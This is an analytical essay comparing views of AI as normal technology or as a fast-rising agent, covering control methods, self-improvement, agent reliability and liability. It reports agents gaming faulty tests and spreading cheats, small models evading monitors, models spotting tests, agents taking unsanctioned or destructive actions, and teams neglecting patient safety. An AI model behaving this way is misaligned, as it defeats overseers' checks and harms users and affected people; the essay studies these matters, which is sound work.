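Even if the prediction about persuasion is correct, it offers limited reassurance. A human swindler who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes 20 attempts a day will find a victim every 50 days on average. An AI that was no more persuasive but held a million conversations a day would find about 1,000 victims daily.

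### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They think discussion has concentrated on two extremes. One relies on the model's alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other requires a person to approve every action, and that person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. Engineers have long used methods between these extremes.

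If a company lets an agent order its supplies, auditors can test the agent before it starts and every few months afterwards. Monitoring software can watch for unusual orders and alert a person when it detects one. A fail-safe can put the system into a harmless state if something breaks, and a circuit breaker can halt all purchases once spending passes a set amount. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets access to the supplier's catalogue and one account, but not to the payroll. The company can also make each order cancellable for a day, so that mistakes can be reversed.

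AI safety researchers have added further methods of control, such as using one model to judge another's proposed actions, or a simple, dependable system to oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to invent many more. They also expect human work to change as it did in factories, where people now monitor and adjust machines that do work once done by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment has made chatbots less offensive and deters casual misuse. But a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could come from a marketer or from someone trying to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whoever wrote the message, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also protect against a misaligned AI.

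Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is near the human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But he doubts that control would work against much more capable systems. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing can stop, and everyone else, for whom a good password is enough. Ordinary security assumes that your own spam filter isn't plotting against you and that your enemies have limited resources. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so it also worries about whether its staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of worrying about whether an AI is aligned.

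Narayanan and Kapoor answer that advances in AI help defenders too, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. They also rely on several layers of defence, which help more if they fail independently. If five safeguards each miss a tenth of dangerous actions, and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 100,000 will get past all five. If a shared flaw defeats all of them 1% of the time, the combined failure rate is at least a thousand times higher. Accidents seldom expose such a flaw, but an adversary would look for it.

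Experiments on this point in METR's *Notes*, a list of the evaluation group's informal research, offer some support to both sides. In August 2025, METR found that leading models struggled to hide what they were doing from monitors. Two months later, it reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, although harder secret tasks were easier to detect. In November 2026, it reported that recent models were getting better at telling tests of alignment from tests of ability, often by noticing that the setting looked fake. This complicates auditing, because a system that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested.

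### Who would release a badly controlled system?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to ensure that most organisations use safeguards, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. Where companies can push the costs of accidents onto others, as steamboat and meatpacking firms once did, regulation can make the companies bear those costs.

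They admit that this hasn't worked for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Alexander gives an example from AI. In July 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" for several hours. The company took it down only briefly, and people kept asking it to settle questions of fact.

*AI is not normal technology* adds that companies racing for the lead have a reason to tolerate errors, including companies that care about safety and believe they must take the lead before someone less careful does. It also notes that the American armed forces already use AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

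Because of that omission, the two sides are often discussing different organisations. The essay's examples are mostly hospitals, car makers and ordinary employers. Alexander writes that the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. The history of self-driving cars is good evidence about firms whose failures happen in public and bring lawsuits, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory that uses an unreleased model on its own research.

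### Is catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk?

In the best-known story of misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no organisation would give such a system the chance to do this. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might run red lights or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

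This argument deals well with an AI that lacks common sense, but less well with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers test for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements removed the doubt. A 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation won't reduce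 that uncertainty much.

Alexander thinks the distinction fails. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. A fact not yet known, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change those estimates as much as a discovery about AI could change estimates of AI risk. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI risk is more like nuclear war than the asteroid, because it depends on billions of future choices about how to use AI. It adds that even a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves priority.

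Narayanan and Kapoor object to multiplying chance by harm in this way. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no agreed model, and personal estimates of its probability often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a good reason to distrust any particular number. Alexander answers that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if things were safe. He recalls early March 2020, when some commentators still treated a global pandemic as too speculative to worry about because the virus had not yet spread as widely outside China as within it.

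The asteroid YR4 seems a poor example for arguing that speculative risks deserve less attention, since astronomers tracked it closely because a 2% chance of impact was worth resolving. By the essay's own definition, research would be more informative about misalignment than about any other risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty.

Alexander also complains that the normal technology view gives no date for what comes after its "normal" period. From its comparison with industrialisation and electricity, he guesses 50 to 100 years, and argues that even this would not justify waiting. He gives the example of antibiotics, which doctors now wish their predecessors had used more sparingly decades ago.

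### Why recursive self-improvement decides so much

Alexander accepts that the safeguards might work indefinitely if AI stayed about as limited as the essay describes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis could fail if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Most of the disagreements about ceilings, safeguards and timing therefore depend on how far AI can speed up AI research.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor treated AI self-improvement as a side issue. They wrote that it might bring unbounded speed-ups in methods, but that AI development already relied heavily on AI. They expected AI's role to keep growing gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment". Alexander replied that his own forecast contains no discontinuity either, and that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

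The two sides also disagree about whether learning has a natural speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the twenty years that self-driving cars took as evidence that it does. Alexander replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and concludes that the limit must be how much AI learns from each example. He expects that to improve along with the rest of AI's abilities.

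Self-improvement had become more prominent in Narayanan's thinking by July 2026, when one of the three parts of his Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, explained why he wasn't very worried about it. The essay had said its account of slow impact would apply even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the keynote, he defended the framework as applying "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement made future effects look very different from past ones. The change is partly one of emphasis, since the September 2025 guide had already conceded that such a discontinuity was possible.

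Narayanan kept the rest of the position. He and Kapoor had argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no capability threshold would have sudden effects, and he told the Seoul audience that nothing a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put them all out of work. He urged them to treat AI as a way to amplify their skills, and to build the judgement and taste that go with it, instead of hurrying to get rich before their skills lost their value.

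Whether AI self-improvement becomes a runaway process depends on whether each advance shortens the time to the next. Suppose AI's research ability takes 12 months to double. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 1.2 times as long, because the easy ideas run out, ten doublings take about 26 years. The first year is the same in both cases, so evidence that AI is speeding up research now can't by itself show which case applies.

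Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar distinction. He breaks the loop into stages in which better AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. He thinks AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, which makes full automation of research likely to come sooner than he had thought. But research effort also depends on computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow everything down, so he considers a runaway "far from inevitable".

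### Can agents do the research?

Benchmarks of AI research mostly use tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster. Research also involves choosing a question and recognising when an idea is failing. In August 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and a large group of colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents on this kind of work. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed what the agents had written and firmly rejected both attempts.

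The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

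Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the study. Co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions. Better surrounding software might fix some of the faults, such as the unspent budget. Trehan and Chopra had found similar problems in January (*Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, 2026). Three of their four attempts at automatically producing a paper failed, and the fourth paper was accepted only by a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

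Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that faster progress on tasks with checkable answers won't by itself produce an intelligence explosion. By Amdahl's law, the steps that agents can't speed up would still limit the pace of the whole process. One reply is that a company could still get a large speed-up from agents that lack good judgement, as long as its human researchers supply it.

The companies' own figures suggest that this is happening, but they are uncertain. METR (2026) found that researchers reported productivity gains of about four times in one of Anthropic's reports and about two times in METR's own work, and noted that both sources included cautions. In an outside assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next 12 months. According to a summary by Globaia, the assessment was a subjective estimate about one company, and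 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration needn't come from AI improving AI. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have got one boost from the same training method at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models and before agents were good enough to help much. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

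### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Newer data come from pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure on 22 November and proposed that companies use it to set shared safety limits. He accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

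Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Ajeya Cotra, one of its contributors, had debated speed limits with Narayanan the year before. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose on average by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

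A self-improvement loop might produce a break that sharp, but there are other explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. One of its leaders described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research had accumulated, and OpenAI then applied it all at once, with much more computing power.

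The measure also misses a good deal of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample was small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesise that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

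Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that because alignment is so uncertain, companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. The essay, by contrast, treated the subject as a side issue in 2025. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, is in a position to attempt such self-improvement.

The next year of data should help distinguish between the explanations. A backlog of human research can be used only once, so if gw is right, the fall in loss should slow as OpenAI works through it. If loss keeps falling just as fast without comparable growth in computing power or staff, AI's own contribution will be the more likely cause, and Narayanan's "unless and until" condition will become relevant.

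## What autonomous agents do to each framing

Companies already let AI systems do long tasks without having someone approve each step. This seems to conflict with the three framings that reject the picture of AI as an agent. How much it conflicts depends on exactly what each framing rules out as an agent, which is easier to see after looking at how developers build one.

### How a large model becomes an agent

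By itself, a large model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by writing a program around it, usually called a harness or scaffold. If a shop's website shows the wrong prices, for example, the harness sends the model a description of the job and a list of tools it can request, such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a request to read the price list. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then replies with a request to run a test. This continues until the model replies without requesting a tool, or until the process reaches a limit on time or money.

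The growing text serves as the agent's short-term memory. On longer jobs, the agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. Teams of agents work much the same way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called magelab. A single file sets out each agent's model, role, tools, contacts and first task. Each agent has a queue of tasks and messages, and goes back to work when something new arrives. The agents can't see one another's reasoning, so they share information only through messages and files.

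Developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks in this loop, so the models learn to choose better actions as well as produce likely text. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reward training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This training is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

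In the website example, the user's instructions supply the goal, the model supplies most of the skill, and the harness lets the model act. People who disagree about whether AI is an agent are often looking at different parts of this system.

### What exactly is not an agent?

The claim that AI is not an agent may mean that the model isn't one, that the whole system of model and harness isn't one, or that society shouldn't treat AI as one, whether or not it is one. Each framing depends on a different one of these claims.

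The tool framing is accurate as a description of AI only if it holds for the whole system. Under Karnofsky's 2012 definition, a program that displays a corrected price list is a tool, and a program that uploads the list to the website is an agent. Every product that does the uploading by itself therefore counts against his prediction that tools would be the norm. Bengio's plan to build non-agentic AI assumes much less, only that developers can still choose to build systems without goals or the ability to act.

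The cultural technology framing is mainly about the model. Gopnik could accept that the website agent pursues a goal and say that it does so by consulting a library, much as a person would. This is consistent, but the framing then explains little about the agent that changed the prices. Reward training weakens the defence further because it changes the model itself, so the agent isn't simply a library with a harness attached. Farrell and Shalizi need a stronger defence than Gopnik does, because they deny that models are even agents in the making, and the behaviour of agents built from those models is evidence about whether they are right.

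The normal technology framing depends only on the claim about society, because Narayanan and Kapoor care about whether people remain in control. An agent that maintained the website for months without help would fit their view, as long as the shop could limit what the agent could access and stop it when necessary. Their view would be hard to defend if agents regularly got past ordinary limits, or if the people in charge could no longer judge what their agents were doing.

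### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of autonomy comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "50% time horizon" was about 110 minutes for o3, a leading OpenAI model when METR added it to its chart in April 2025. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months, and at that rate a horizon of 110 minutes would reach 16 hours in just over a year.

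METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the number measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

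Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the chart exaggerates earlier progress more than recent progress, since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

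METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), summarizes its findings. According to Newsroom America, one of the new tasks was to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, but the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

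Other results from the same month support the same conclusion. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

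These tests measure what agents can do, which may differ a lot from what people let them do. Software developers already hand agents much of their work, while the public has been slower to use them for everyday errands.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one failed step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

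Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, apply the same formula to an agent that buys supplies for a company. It has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about customisation, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 26%. Ding and Wang put much of the blame on the agent's surroundings. Websites shuffle their search results and list out-of-stock items. People can tolerate this, but it can derail a program. Ding and Wang would rather rebuild such systems for agents than wait for agents that can handle anything. Both work at Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces and might well profit from the rebuilding. Still, their proposal has a precedent in factories, whose owners got the most from electric motors after redesigning the factory around them.

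The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never retries a failed step. If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its failed steps, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But some failed steps can't be repaired. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

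The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long agents take to become reliable at tasks they can already sometimes do. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, an agent that finishes half of all 16-hour tasks can finish 99% of tasks only if they take a person about 14 minutes or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, but it expects the trend to be similar to the one at 50%. With a doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours in about two years. That is a real lag, but much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The calculation covers only tidy tasks with checkable results, and it assumes that the trend continues.

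Measurements by Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues are less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They ran each task five times. In further tests they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

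The progress was also uneven. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. Most coped well when a tool failed. But agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and many were still sensitive to rewording, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

This result depends partly on the scoring. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, but three successes score 0.04. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.04, although its user is better off. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from ability on purpose, and a business can plan around a task that always fails. But the scoring makes a model look unreliable while it is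 partway through mastering a kind of task, and its score could rise quickly afterwards.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks like these cover only a small part of real work. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore also turned to what they call open-world evaluations. In April 2026, they and many colleagues introduced CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. Their August study was a similar test, in which experts rejected both papers that agents had produced.

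A system that sometimes books the wrong flight can still be an agent, but its unreliability affects how soon people can stop checking its work. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. Someone who reads an assistant's work before using it can tolerate unpredictable failures one time in ten, but a company can't leave the same system to deal with customers alone. The reliability research therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption, but it doesn't support the tool or cultural technology framings' claims about agency.

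### Cheating by example

Some of what agents do is hard to describe without mentioning goals or social influence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, which were separate runs of a few models.

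When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled accepted or rejected. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it held a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

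Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread of cheating. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, as when people break a rule after seeing others get away with it. Or the record may just supply a method, since language models readily copy solutions that appear in their text. The second explanation would fit the view of Farrell and colleagues, who see large models as systems that reproduce and rearrange patterns.

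Copying can't be the whole explanation, however. It fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was identical. Agents also cheated when there was no cheat to copy. Of 68 agents working alone with an empty record, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. And when agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

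It is natural to say that these agents were trying to pass the test, but whatever they learned from their teammates didn't last. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. A person who had discovered that cheating works would probably remember it for longer.

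Farrell and Shalizi could also claim some support from the results. The word "accepted" is a coarse-graining, because it records that the code passed but not how. The agents acted on that summary, much as grain buyers in Chicago relied on the official grade of wheat. So ideas about social technologies can help explain agents, even if the framing was meant to replace talk of agents.

The results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

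### Teams in which nobody checks

Srinivasan and colleagues found a problem in teams that had no bad example to follow. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager agent and eight coders to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals but couldn't meet both, so they had to decide which to sacrifice.

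Teams of agents wrote programs that missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, and small with two less capable models. But more capable models didn't have larger gaps on every task. When agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

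The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest a reason. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours in a statistical analysis, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

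Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

This could be read as agents shirking or as tools that somebody arranged badly. Each coder mostly did its assigned job, which Srinivasan and colleagues point out can be sensible behaviour. On either reading, the remedy comes from ordinary management. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, but it fits less well with the hope that aligning each model would be enough.

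The evidence is limited because all five models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the transcripts. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

### Low risk, mostly for lack of ability

Agents sometimes exceed the limits people set for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test.

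In October, METR published a review of whether such lapses could lead to disaster. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

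The conclusion that the risk is low gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. The reasons for it give less, because safety that comes from a lack of ability shrinks as models improve. Doubts about monitoring are also a bigger problem for them than for people who rely on alignment, since monitoring is one of the safeguards their argument depends on.

Institutions have begun to talk about agents as actors. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). In October, The Next Web reported Satya Nadella's argument that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI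 models as insider risks*). Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

This advice is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, though it sounds like the picture of AI as an employee. Companies restrict what their staff can access because even honest people make mistakes and lose passwords, so they don't need a theory of anyone's motives. The comparison to an employee does add the concern that an insider may find a way around the controls, which few people have about a spreadsheet.

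Narayanan defended the normal technology view the same month on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The episode discussed whether AI is an "alien mind" or similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map. Its title matches the essay's argument that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also gains power. Deployed agents make this argument both more useful and harder to rely on. A model with a company's passwords has power that the same model lacks in a chat window, so restricting permissions reduces the danger. But an agent with few permissions can't do much work, so customers will keep wanting to grant more.

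### Does talk of goals prove anything?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and reply that "goal" is only a convenient word. Saying that a chess computer wants to protect its queen helps people predict its moves, but few of them think the machine wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks that terms such as "hallucination" and "rogue agency" do harm because they distort how people understand the technology and misdirect both public concern and the law. A language model performs exactly the same operation whether its output is true or false, Sinha argues, so calling its errors "hallucinations" wrongly implies a mind that normally perceives the truth. Sinha makes the same complaint about "rogue agency" in reports of incidents with agents.

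The reply is right that successful prediction doesn't prove that a system has an inner life, but it may still be evidence about the system's nature. Dennett himself thought that having beliefs and goals consists largely in being predictable in this way. A company deciding whether to give an agent its passwords also mainly needs to predict what the agent will do. "The model produces probable text" is true of every agent in Vaid's experiments, but it doesn't help the company much in predicting what an agent will do when honest work fails a test. "The agent will look for some way to pass" is more useful, at least for the models that cheated.

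Researchers can also measure how well goal language fits a system. A system that really pursues a goal should find another route when someone blocks the first, and it should behave the same way when nothing relevant to the goal has changed. Today's agents are fairly good at finding other routes, since they retry failed steps and get past faulty tests. They do worse at staying consistent, because rewording a request can still change whether they succeed. Their goals also seem to come mostly from their instructions and surroundings, and to fade when the conversation ends.

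Farrell and Shalizi's claim that models have no motives of their own is therefore easier to defend than the *Science* article's wider claim that it is a mistake to discuss them as agents. Agents that kept a continuous memory for months would be a harder test of Farrell and Shalizi's claim.

| Framing | Its claim about agency | What would count against it | What researchers and users have observed |
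|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, as a description | Advanced systems display answers, and people decide and act | Widespread use of systems that act without approval of each step | Agents do much of the work in software, but few everyday errands such as ordering a ride |
| Tool, as a design goal | Developers can build very capable systems without goals | Systems trained only to predict start pursuing goals, or prove far less useful than agents | The case is still mostly theoretical, and the studies of agents don't test it |
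| Cultural technology | A large model is not primarily an agent and has no motives of its own | Aims that last across tasks and that instructions, examples and surroundings don't explain | Many agents cheated to pass a test, but the effect of a bad example mostly faded when a fresh agent took over |
| Normal technology | People should treat AI as a tool, and can control systems that act alone | Ordinary limits, monitoring and management stop working as agents improve | Reliability lags behind accuracy, and a safety lead helps teams. METR credits low risk mainly to limited capability and doubts Anthropic's monitoring |

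## Who answers for what an AI system does

Calling AI a tool keeps legal responsibility with people. Someone injured by a hammer sues the person who swung it, or the manufacturer if the head flew off. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma legislator, who called AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer.

This reasoning is harder to apply when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody chose. Suppose an accountancy firm buys an agent and tells it to cut the firm's data storage costs. The agent finds an old password in a file, logs in to a client's server and deletes the client's backups. The firm didn't ask for that. The company that sold the agent and the developer of the model inside it had both tested it on hundreds of similar jobs without seeing anything like this. None of the three wanted or expected the deletion.

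Many accident claims depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. If nobody was careless, the client may have no one to claim from. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, so "nobody expected this" will become a weaker defence as more failures by AI agents become public.

### A promise from a chatbot

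The best-known case so far involved a chatbot that gave information but took no actions. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required passengers to apply before flying. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

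According to the ruling quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal said that this argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's reading of the airline's argument, though news reports often attribute it to the airline.

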